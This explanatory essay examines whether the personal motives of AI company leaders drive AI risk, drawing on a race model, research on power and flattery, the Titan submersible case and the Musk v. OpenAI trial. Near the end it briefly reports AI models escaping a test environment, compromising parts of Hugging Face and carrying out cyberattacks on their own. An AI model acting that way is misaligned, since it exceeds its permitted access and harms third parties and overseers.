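*How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises Roose's portraits of Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. In this telling, Amodei deeply distrusts Altman. He has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped start the American atomic bomb project because he feared Nazi Germany would build the weapon first, and who then fought to restrain its use. VandeHei concludes that Amodei wants to arrive "before the reckless do", but isn't sure whether the reckless are China or Altman.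 Hassabis had expected scientists and world leaders to develop AI in a laboratory and show it to the public only after solving the big problems. VandeHei portrays him as forced into a race he did not want.

These are one journalist's readings of another journalist's portraits, so they are weak evidence of what these people privately want. The headline of Here & Now's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) goes further, describing the feuds as "driving the AI race". Even a detailed account of the feuds can't establish that, because investors and customers would have pushed the companies to compete even if their leaders had been close friends.

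The feuds have led to more AI companies. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control the technology. That fear also appears in court evidence on the later struggle for OpenAI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic after disagreements, including over how seriously to take the danger, and Musk presented xAI as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. Each founder may have been right about the company he distrusted, but in the race model, adding teams raises the danger even if every new team has good intentions. Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier can set standards that others feel pressure to copy, which he calls a race to the top. The model leaves out this effect because its teams can't gain anything from a reputation for safety.

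### Whether "better me than my rival" is hubris

Cowen thinks each of these leaders sincerely believes that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI, and that the world would be best off if his own company won. He considers it too cynical to explain their behaviour by money, since they already have plenty. In his view, they want power, in the broad sense of being able to get things done, and they see their selfish and altruistic reasons for wanting it as closely aligned. He thinks they do worry about safety, but even more about someone else winning.

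If Cowen is right, a leader in the race model could reach an enmity close to 1 without any spite, by concluding that a rival with a working, controllable AI would use it to dominate everybody else. Appeals to conscience would then do little to slow him down, because he would believe that hurrying was the right thing to do.

Cowen's evidence is that companies keep investing more in computing power despite talk of a pause, and he says a theory that cannot explain this is failing. Most theories can explain it, because a leader would buy more computing power whether the aim was to keep a distrusted rival from winning, to satisfy investors or to enjoy being first. The investment shows that the companies are still racing, but it doesn't show which of these motives is behind the race.

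A better test of a leader's motives would be how they respond to a rival they have no reason to distrust. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A leader who only feared untrustworthy rivals would welcome such a project, while one who wanted to be first would keep finding reasons why no other project qualified. But outsiders would find it hard to distinguish the second leader from one whose rivals really were untrustworthy.

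A leader can sincerely believe that they would handle powerful AI better than anyone else and still be wrong. If four leaders each believe this, at least three of them are wrong, assuming a common standard. Those three are showing overplacement, the tendency to overrate oneself relative to others, although it is impossible to tell from this argument which leader is the exception, or whether there is one. The leaders could still all be right to distrust one another, since it is possible that nobody can be trusted with powerful AI.

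Some leaders have good evidence for distrusting a rival. Amodei worked at OpenAI for years, so his opinion of Altman rests partly on direct experience. In general, however, leaders know far more about their own company's safety work than about a rival's. Moore and Healy's account of overplacement implies that people who know little about others mostly keep their prior expectations of them. A founder who left a company in anger would expect the worst of it, and would see very little of its later safety work. Distrusting rivals is also convenient for leaders, because it lets them see their own ambition as a duty.

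A leader who is right that he is safer than his rival may still be wrong to race. Suppose that his own victory would carry a 10% risk of disaster and his rival's a 20% risk. If he stays out, the risk is 20%. If he joins, he has an even chance of winning, but the competition makes both companies hurry and raises their risks by half, to 15% and 30%. The overall risk is then 22.5%, so joining makes things worse even though he is twice as safe as his rival. In this example, joining reduces the risk only if the rival is more than three times as dangerous as he is. A leader who wrongly put the rival's risk at 40% could sincerely say that he expected joining to lower the overall risk from 40% to 37.5%.

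Whether the belief is hubris depends partly on how the leader holds it. It could be sound judgement if he has estimated how much the race itself adds to the danger and lets outsiders check the claim that his company is safer. It is closer to hubris if he has the power to act on it and treats every challenge as proof that the critic doesn't understand the stakes. A leader could be right about a rival's faults and still be far too confident about his own virtues.

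Cowen favours an outcome in which the leading companies all roughly tie, since he sees the rivalry as ordinary competition at higher stakes. In the race model, however, a near tie is the most dangerous situation. With a lead of 0.05 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the stronger team's safety is only 0.1. The two views differ because Armstrong and colleagues do not consider what a safe winner might do with so much power, while Cowen does not assume that the race ends with a single winner whose carelessness could cause a catastrophe. A clear lead for a careful company is safer if accidents are the main danger, but a tie is safer if the main danger is one person gaining too much power.

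Rivals who distrust each other can still agree on rules. Within a five-week period in the summer of 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a detailed statement of their views, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found their diagnoses and proposals for regulation remarkably similar. In September, Amodei argued that companies should slow the development of their most powerful models so that safety work could catch up. According to Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026), Amodei's proposed limits depend on industry-wide coordination, and Altman suggested that the leading companies were already discussing collective action.

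A leader's offer to slow down if everyone else does could come from sincere distrust of rivals, profit-seeking or status competition. It shows why a binding rule could work where goodwill has failed, since a leader can accept the rule without changing his opinion of his rivals. The company in second place may be the hardest to persuade, because a rule that slows everyone equally would preserve the front-runner's lead.

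## Why warnings stop reaching powerful leaders

An overconfident leader can still make a safe decision if somebody warns her and she takes the warning seriously. Success can make both less likely. It brings power and praise, which make her more confident in her own judgement, so she gives other people's advice less weight. Staff notice that objecting achieves nothing or gets people fired, and they stop doing it. Nobody then corrects her mistakes, and the lack of objections makes her even more confident.

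MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Modern Executives Are More Susceptible to Hubris Than Ever* describes much of this loop. Repeated success makes leaders less open to criticism, and subordinates who notice the change may keep quiet for fear of retribution. Researchers have mostly tested the steps one at a time, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

### Power and advice

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports four studies of how power affects the use of advice. In one experiment, 254 adults looked at photographs of three jars of coins and estimated how much money each contained. The researchers randomly assigned them to write about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Everyone then saw another person's estimates, which were correct to the nearest dollar, and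 could revise their own.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Someone who first guesses $20, sees advice of $30 and settles on $22 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. These were the averages:

| Subject of the essay | Weight on advice | Confidence in first estimates (1 to 7) |
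|---|---|---|
| Having power | 0.19 | 4.32 |
| Recent meals | 0.26 | 3.96 |
| Lacking power | 0.28 | 3.90 |

The people who remembered having power were more confident than those who remembered lacking it, but their first estimates were no more accurate.

A difference this small could still change a close decision. Suppose a leader puts the chance of disaster at 1%, her safety team puts it at 5%, and, as in the earlier example, a release is worthwhile only if the chance is below 2%. With a weight on advice of 0.28, she revises her estimate to 2.1% and holds the model back, but with a weight of 0.19, she revises it to 1.8% and releases it. Averaging the two estimates would have given her 3%.

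In another experiment, 126 students estimated tuition fees at seven universities and received real advice of varying quality. Those who had written about having power again gave the advice less weight (0.19, compared with 0.25 for the others). Their final estimates were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the others, but chance could plausibly explain that gap (p = 0.086). The evidence that they wasted good advice is stronger. Their errors were $1,542 larger than if they had always averaged their own estimate with the advice, compared with $498 for the other group.

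Guessing fees after writing a short essay is very different from running a company, and experiments that try to change behaviour with brief tasks like this have often failed to replicate. However, See and colleagues found the same pattern in a survey of 208 employed people about to start a business degree. Participants rated their own power at work, and about four coworkers of each participant rated how open that person was to advice. Those who reported more power were rated less open to advice, though the link was weak. Coworkers also tended to rate people who took advice as good leaders, so an executive who ignores advice in order to look strong may look like a worse leader instead.

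### Praise from journalists and colleagues

Mathew Hayward, Violina Rindova and Timothy Pollock proposed in 2004 that media celebrity makes chief executives overconfident. Journalists tend to credit a company's success to the person in charge, even when the market or luck had a lot to do with it. A leader who believes the coverage comes to overrate her own judgement and sticks with whatever made her famous. They did not test this theory with data of their own.

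*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) tested a similar idea about praise from colleagues. The researchers surveyed 451 chief executives of American companies, and 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with such executives. The colleagues reported how often in the past year they had exaggerated a chief executive's insight in a compliment, or had stressed their agreement without fully agreeing. The average colleague admitted to 3.6 exaggerated compliments that year. The researchers had contacted about 13 colleagues for each chief executive who replied, so a typical chief executive may have received roughly one such compliment a week.

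Some of the flattery involved leaving things out. One manager told the researchers about praising a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period. The manager "didn't mention" that conditions in the industry had been improving at the time, which might have explained the recovery.

Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing how leaders rated their own strategic judgement and leadership with how the leaders' own colleagues rated them. Leaders who received more flattery overrated themselves more. When their companies fell behind competitors, these overconfident leaders were less likely to change strategy, and the poor results tended to continue. *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012) reports that much-flattered heads of underperforming companies were up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs.

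Leaders who received more flattery heard just as much bad news about their company's performance, strategy and competitors as those who received less, but the flattery seems to have affected how they interpreted it. A leader who is sure that her strategy is sound can blame poor results on the economy or on subordinates who carried it out badly.

The causation might also run the other way, with overconfident leaders attracting flatterers. The results held when the researchers controlled for earlier overconfidence, for the 313 leaders with enough data, and for scores on the narcissism index. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was modest, though, at 0.24. Favourable press coverage had a similar correlation with overconfidence, at 0.22, which lends some support to the theory about media celebrity. Leaders who sought strategic advice from people who were not their friends, or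 from people with different career backgrounds, made more changes.

AI assistants can flatter a leader too. In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues reported three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more certain of their views and more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence. People also considered these chatbots unbiased.

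The participants in that research were not managers, but in another experiment published in 2025, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident than those who talked to their peers, and made worse forecasts. Flattery may not have been the reason, since a fluent, detailed answer can also raise confidence.

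### Why staff stop speaking up

Managers sometimes discourage criticism because they feel insecure. Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel found in 2014 that managers at an oil and gas company who doubted their own competence asked employees for fewer ideas, and that their employees spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers made some participants feel less capable in a manager's role. Those participants became defensive, which led them to ask for less input, give a worse evaluation to an employee who spoke up and be less willing to use the employee's suggestion.

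This is compatible with the finding that confident people ignore advice, because a leader can be certain about a particular decision and still fear looking incompetent. Such a leader has two reasons to avoid criticism. Trying to reduce her confidence could therefore backfire if she takes it as an attack on her competence.

Employees also have practical reasons to keep quiet. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises 2012 research by Burris that began with managers in 281 restaurants. When employees spoke up to challenge existing practices rather than defend them, managers rated them as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas.

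Silence can then mislead a leader who doesn't realise that people are afraid to speak. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that her engineers would certainly know about it. If they would speak up with probability $q$, the chance of a flaw when nobody has said anything is

$$\frac{0.1(1-q)}{0.1(1-q)+0.9}.$$

Suppose an executive thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. Her staff would object only if it were, and they say nothing. If she believes they would speak up about a real danger nine times in ten, their silence lowers her estimate to about 1%. If fear means they would speak up only two times in ten, the chance is still about 8%. Her reasoning is sound, but her mistaken belief about her staff makes her underestimate the danger by a factor of more than seven. A leader who has recently dismissed a critic may hear fewer objections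 and conclude that the problem has gone away.

The survey of flattery provides little evidence about whether employees withhold bad news from a chief executive, because most of the colleagues in it were directors or worked at other companies. They had less to lose by delivering bad news than an employee whom the chief executive could fire.

### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a doctor, and Jonathan Davidson, a psychiatrist, proposed in 2009 that power can bring on a personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They listed 14 signs, five of which they considered unique to the syndrome. A leader had to show at least three signs, including at least one of those five, to be diagnosed with it.

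Several signs of hubris syndrome resemble those of narcissism, such as excessive concern with image. Others include contempt for advice and a loss of contact with reality. The signs unique to the syndrome include identifying oneself with the nation or organisation and being certain that history or God will prove one right. Personality disorders normally appear by early adulthood and last, but Owen and Davidson thought that this one develops after someone has held power for a while and usually fades when they lose it.

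The main objection to Owen and Davidson's account of hubris syndrome is that it turns a description of conduct into a disease. If contempt for advice is a sign of the syndrome, the syndrome can't explain why a leader ignored advice. A medical explanation would need evidence of an illness apart from the behaviour itself, but Owen and Davidson relied on the public record of American presidents and British prime ministers over a century. They also knew how each career had ended, and that knowledge can affect whether a leader's stubbornness looks like courage or a symptom.

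The standard psychiatric manuals do not recognise hubris syndrome, and Owen and Davidson themselves put a question mark after "an acquired personality disorder" in their title. A diagnosis may also make a leader seem less responsible for his choices and distract from the people around him who chose not to object.

The claim that power itself makes leaders contemptuous of advice is more useful than a diagnosis, because researchers can test it without calling that contempt a disease. If the claim is true, the same person should listen less after years in charge and more after leaving. A successor would eventually develop the same habits, so limiting time in office might help more than choosing a humbler person.

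### The loss of the Titan

On 18 June 2023, the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. The pilot was Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, the company that owned and operated the vessel. According to Michigan Public (2025), the chair of the official investigation called the deaths preventable. Deliso (2025) reports in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* that the investigators singled out Rush as a major reason for the disaster.

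Titan carried its passengers in a carbon fibre cylinder, which OceanGate had glued to titanium rings at each end. Submersible operators commonly ask a classification society, an independent technical body, to review a new design, witness its tests and inspect the finished craft. Rush refused to do this for Titan, although the support ship that towed it out to sea had a classification. OceanGate argued in 2019 that explaining each new idea to outsiders would slow innovation, and that operator error caused most accidents. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), no country or classification society had registered, certified or inspected Titan.

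David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, criticised the Titan submersible in an inspection report in January 2018. OceanGate dismissed him. He later testified that he had lost his job for raising concerns, and said, "I knew that hull would fail," according to The Jerusalem Post. He meant Titan's first hull, which OceanGate withdrew in 2019 after it was damaged, not the replacement that imploded.

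Lochridge also complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator of workplace safety. OceanGate sued him. DredgeWire's *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings* (2025) calls this a SLAPP suit, a lawsuit meant to silence a critic. Lochridge eventually settled and dropped his complaint.

The regulator did not investigate the complaint in time or coordinate properly with the U.S. Coast Guard. Coast Guard investigators call this a missed opportunity and think early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its plans for the Titanic.

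In 2018, members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, also drafted a letter urging OceanGate to have Titan classified. Rob McCallum, an expedition leader, gave Rush similar advice by email. Rush replied that he had heard too often that he was going to kill someone, and added, "I take this as a serious personal insult." Treating a technical warning as an insult gave him a reason not to examine it.

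OceanGate relied heavily on sensors instead of classification. The sensors listened for cracking and measured how the hull deformed under pressure. The Jerusalem Post reports that Rush set all the alert thresholds and was completely opposed to an audible alarm. This meant that he decided how bad the readings had to be before the system alerted him.

In July 2022, people aboard the submersible Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced from its 80th dive. The hull's strain readings shifted afterwards, but OceanGate kept using the hull without a proper inspection. The National Transportation Safety Board found that OceanGate's analysis of the sensor data was flawed (*Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan*, 2025). Over the following winter, the company did no preventative maintenance on the hull and left it exposed to the weather.

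Titan's 13 dives to the depth of the Titanic in 2021 and 2022 were weak evidence that its hull was safe, though they probably made Rush more confident and may have looked like proof that the critics were wrong. Even a hull with a 5% chance of failing on each dive would survive 13 of them about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). Each dive also put the carbon fibre under enormous pressure again, which may have weakened the hull, and OceanGate had never established how many dives it could withstand.

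By 2023, few people were in a position to correct Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive. The U.S. Coast Guard report on the Titan submersible disaster lists the firing of senior staff, and the threat of more firings, among the main causes because they discouraged employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. It also says that the lack of outside oversight and experienced employees let Rush ignore vital inspections and data.

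OceanGate had safety procedures, and its crew followed several of them on the last morning. They held a briefing, completed their checks and took a compulsory five-minute pause before the dive to review their equipment. These steps did not make up for the missing analysis of the hull. At 10:47 a.m., those aboard Titan sent a message that they had dropped two weights to slow the descent, and the submersible imploded about seven seconds later.

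Titan shows the whole loop in one company, but investigators wrote a 335-page report on it because it ended in disaster. They don't study leaders who ignore similar warnings and turn out to be right, so we can't use the case to estimate how often ignoring critics leads to catastrophe. The 2018 warnings, however, came before anyone knew the outcome.

### Whether another leader would have stopped

Rush took the same risk as his passengers, which suggests that he believed Titan was safe enough. He resembles the executives who held on to their stock options because they trusted their own judgement, except that he risked his life rather than money. He may instead have known the danger and accepted it for glory, as Carlsmith says many people have, but he was probably not exposing others to a danger he wanted to avoid himself. His death also adds to Carlsmith's doubts about fear of death as a deterrent,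 because sharing a danger restrains a leader only if he believes the danger is real.

OceanGate was also short of money. U.S. Coast Guard investigators found that senior leaders let financial shortfalls and customers' expectations take priority over the authority of the mission director, who was responsible for each dive. The company had already run four missions that year without reaching the Titanic, and passengers and their companions had paid a total of $700,000 for the final one. Any chief executive in that position would have been under pressure to dive.

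The result of the counterfactual test probably depends on when the replacement took over. In early 2018, OceanGate had not yet taken a paying customer to the Titanic, and a new leader could have read Lochridge's report and paid for further tests. Other submersible companies also had to make money, yet many had their craft classified, so the market did not force OceanGate to refuse classification. Most replacements would probably have been more cautious than Rush at that point.

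Anyone who replaced Rush in June 2023 would have inherited a damaged hull, a shortage of cash and customers who had already paid. The financial pressure was much stronger by then, though Rush had partly caused it by building the business around a craft that no outside body had approved. But a newcomer who had not spent years defending the hull might have asked an engineer to explain the strain readings before diving.

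## What is known about the leaders of AI companies

Most of the public evidence about the leaders of frontier AI companies comes from one lawsuit, a few journalists and the leaders themselves. Much more of it concerns OpenAI than any other company. By contrast, investigators could reconstruct Stockton Rush's decisions because they had OceanGate's records and could question its staff.

Each kind of evidence about leaders' motives has a weakness. Witnesses in court face penalties for lying, but they may have a fortune at stake and be recalling events from nine years earlier. Emails and journals written at the time are free of hindsight, but the lawyers on each side choose which lines to make public. Journalists can talk to far more people, but some of those people hold a grudge or run a competing company. Leaders can tailor their public statements to their audience.

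### The fight for control of OpenAI

In 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The case made public many private messages about a 2017 quarrel.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. Market pressure is enough to explain this, since anyone running OpenAI would have needed the money. It doesn't explain as clearly why the founders then fell out over who would be in charge. OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive.

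Musk's own email was milder than that. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and fellow co-founder Ilya Sutskever would hold three seats. As investors joined, the board might grow to 16, leaving Musk with a quarter of the votes.

But under the same proposal, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could therefore keep a newcomer out. Musk would have appointed four of the seven, so his control would have shrunk only if his appointees allowed it.

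A week later, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email on behalf of himself and Brockman, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record. They worried that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental task a person can.) They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", and did not want to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

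Musk might have wanted control for ordinary reasons. He had donated $38 million, and a person who supplies most of a venture's money usually expects a large say in it. He may also have sincerely believed that the technology was safest with him. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk's real concern was winning the race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said the case was about Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, not Musk.

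Sutskever and Brockman wrote that Musk had told them he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. If they reported him accurately, a personal motive explains this better than the need for capital or fear of Google. He might still have been making a practical point about clear lines of authority.

Altman testified that Musk also wanted control to pass to Musk's children after his death. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) had made a similar claim before the trial, and added that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Both accounts come from Musk's opponents. In court, Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. He traced the company's origins to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him a "specieist", someone biased in favour of his own species (Fortune,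 2026). The remark could have both hurt Musk and alarmed him about what Google would build, so the story is compatible with both rivalry and sincere belief.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to Altman and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also credited him with standing his ground on Musk's control when they had been ready to drop the subject.

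Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The email from 2017 partly supports him, since it confirms that he resisted giving Musk control. However, he also wanted the top job. He could have opposed Musk because he thought nobody should have that much power or because he wanted Musk out of the way.

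### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers relied heavily on a private journal Brockman kept in 2017. In one entry he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics" (Fortune, 2026). At the trial, Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money (Newsday, 2026). Musk's lawyer Molo asked why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

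Brockman's wish to become a billionaire is weak evidence of a personal motive in the sense used here, because the prospect of so much money would influence almost anyone in his position. The wish also did not clearly favour siding with or against Musk. In the September email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the hope of financial returns had kept them from challenging Musk's demand for control, but in Brockman's journal, money was a reason to reject Musk's terms.

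A more revealing line dates from November 2017, after a meeting in which Musk doubted that anyone would give OpenAI the sums it needed. Brockman wrote that if they succeeded, "we'll really have shown him that we can outperform him", and added that Musk was great at fundraising. This is status competition in a document that Brockman did not expect anyone else to read. But the line concerned raising money rather than safety, and plenty of people enjoy proving a doubter wrong without basing important decisions on it.

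The most damaging lines in court were about honesty. Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a declared social purpose.) He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

OpenAI replies that Musk quoted these lines out of context. It says Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to accept new terms from Musk, thought it would be deceptive to accept them and then change course, and so never did. The longer extracts fit this reading, since in them Brockman works out what he could not honestly promise. But he also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and expected Musk to say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him in the end.

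### The verdict

After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported this finding, adopted it, and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal.

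No court has decided whether Altman and Brockman betrayed the nonprofit, or whether Musk sued out of principle or to hurt a competitor. OpenAI maintains that he wanted to help xAI, his own AI company. According to a filing by OpenAI's lawyers, Musk asked Brockman two days before the trial whether he was interested in settling. When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk answered that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge did not admit the exchange as evidence. If the filing is accurate, Musk's reply is a sign of hostility, but he may also have made the threat to get a better settlement.

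Sarah Kreps of Cornell University saw the trial as a reminder of how much the future of AI depends on a few powerful people and their rivalries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The 2017 messages support the premise that leaders had discretion, since four people settled among themselves, mostly by email, who would control a future frontier AI company. The messages are weaker evidence about safety decisions, because OpenAI had nothing dangerous to release at the time.

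### Forecasts in the founders' emails

The emails also contain dated predictions, which the lawyers did not argue about much. These allow a rough check on overconfidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the person.

| Writer and date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, June 2017 | OpenAI would master the one-on-one version of the video game Dota in a month | It took two months |
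| Sutskever, July 2017 | OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) by the end of August | It did not |
| Sutskever, July 2017 | Robotics should be completely solved within three years | It was not |
| Brockman, January 2018 | OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years | It did not |

Brockman's prediction matters most here. He wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on this path, so he overestimated, or at least overstated, both its chance of success and its rank among competitors. A leader who believed in 2018 that safety would be solved in three years would have had less reason to slow down.

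Musk made the opposite mistake with even more certainty. In a December 2018 email, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. They did change, so he was not strictly wrong, but he had also dismissed the idea that several hundred million dollars would help. In the same email, he compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, and said Bezos's ego kept him from seeing how far behind Blue Origin was.

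All these people had a reason to exaggerate. Sutskever and Brockman were writing to their biggest donor and wanted more money, while Musk wanted OpenAI to change course. Researchers in many fields also underestimate how long things will take. The predictions are therefore good evidence that early OpenAI was overconfident, or talked as if it were, but weak evidence about any one founder's character.

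### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken to more than 100 people. It drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the article's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The board dismissed Altman in 2023 partly because of Sutskever's memos, and he returned days later.

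In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz describe a pattern of smaller incidents rather than a single decisive piece of evidence. In these incidents, many people concluded that they could not rely on what Altman told them. The allegation closest to a safety decision is that he deceived some directors and executives about the safety testing that certain products required. If that is true, people whose job was to check him had false information.

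Senior people at OpenAI once considered a proposal to have world powers such as the United States, China and Russia bid against each other for the company's technology. Some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI says it was one of many ideas it considered for a time, and nothing came of it. A company desperate for money might entertain such an idea under almost any leader, and the fact that OpenAI dropped it suggests that internal objections, or second thoughts, had some effect.

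According to Farrow, Altman acknowledged that he had had some problems of the kind his critics describe. Altman put them down to a dislike of conflict and a wish to please people, and said he had changed over time. Farrow finds this plausible. He does not consider Altman a villain, and thinks Altman often believes what he says when he says it.

If Farrow is right, the personal motive at work is a dislike of conflict rather than hubris or ambition. It could still distort a safety decision. Suppose the safety team and the product team each leave a meeting with the chief executive thinking he agrees with them. They discover the disagreement only just before the launch, when a delay is most expensive and the product team is most likely to win. Farrow also cites a person close to Altman who said Altman seems to lack any self-doubt, which is closer to overconfidence.

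Some of the sources had interests of their own. Sutskever and Amodei both later founded competing companies, although they wrote their memos while still at OpenAI. Farrow says he received nearly a dozen calls from rivals, officials and investors who repeated damaging claims about Altman's private life. He investigated the claims for months and found no evidence for them. Some of the material came from intermediaries for Musk, a few of them paid. Musk declined to be interviewed, though people acting for him responded to some of the findings. So accusations about character can be a tactic in the rivalry between AI companies, and a claim is not more likely to be true just because many people in the industry repeat it.

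Several witnesses at the trial, including the former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Their testimony is somewhat more credible because they gave it under oath, but it is only partly independent of the article, because many of the same people and events appear in both.

### Altman on the "ring of power"

Days after the article appeared, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Altman responded to both in a blog post, calling the article "incendiary", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He admitted to many mistakes and called himself a flawed person in an exceptionally complex situation.

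Sam Altman offered a theory of why the leaders of AI companies fight so much. He wrote that the prospect of AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic and "makes people do crazy things", referring to the magic ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that corrupts almost everyone who wants to use it. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* explains that Altman was comparing the ring to the "totalizing philosophy" of wanting to be the one who controls AGI, not to AGI itself.

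A sitting chief executive said that a desire for control distorts behaviour in his own industry, which is close to the claim that personal motives create AI risk. But he had just come under attack for his own conduct, and his theory that the situation drives people crazy spreads the blame widely. He also did not name any decision that this dynamic had changed.

If the theory is true, replacing one leader would achieve little, because the ring would corrupt the next holder too. The craving for control would then resemble the contempt for advice that Owen and Davidson attribute to power itself. Altman's proposed remedy, which fits this theory, is to share the technology widely and keep democratic systems in control. He says OpenAI wants to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power." PC Gamer asks why an unelected leader should be a stakeholder if the aim is to democratise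 AI.

### Models that companies held back

AI companies have also shown restraint, and the same three explanations apply to it. It helps to consider what a leader had to give up in each case. A leader who delays a model alone loses time and perhaps customers, but calling for everyone to slow down requires no sacrifice until the others agree.

OpenAI paused some of its work on a model called Astra in August 2026. This may have been the first public case of a frontier AI company slowing a model because of concerns about hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI said it would still release Astra eventually. In July, it had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Customers, lawyers and governments would have pressured any chief executive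 after an incident like that, so market incentives explain the pause about as well as conscience does. The pause is still some evidence against the idea that OpenAI's leaders would sacrifice anything to be first.

Anthropic did not follow with a pause of its own, saying that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This judgement could be accurate, or it could be overplacement, an exaggerated belief that one is better than others. An outsider would need test results from both companies to tell which. Anthropic has itself reported cases in which its models carried out cyberattacks on their own.

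In April, however, Anthropic had given its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. It gave up revenue from a general release, at least for a while. Either a sincere fear of misuse or a fear of being blamed for the first large attack could explain this. A restricted launch can also add to a company's prestige, because a model that is too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. If Anthropic's leaders were seeking that prestige, their personal ambition would have led to a safer decision.

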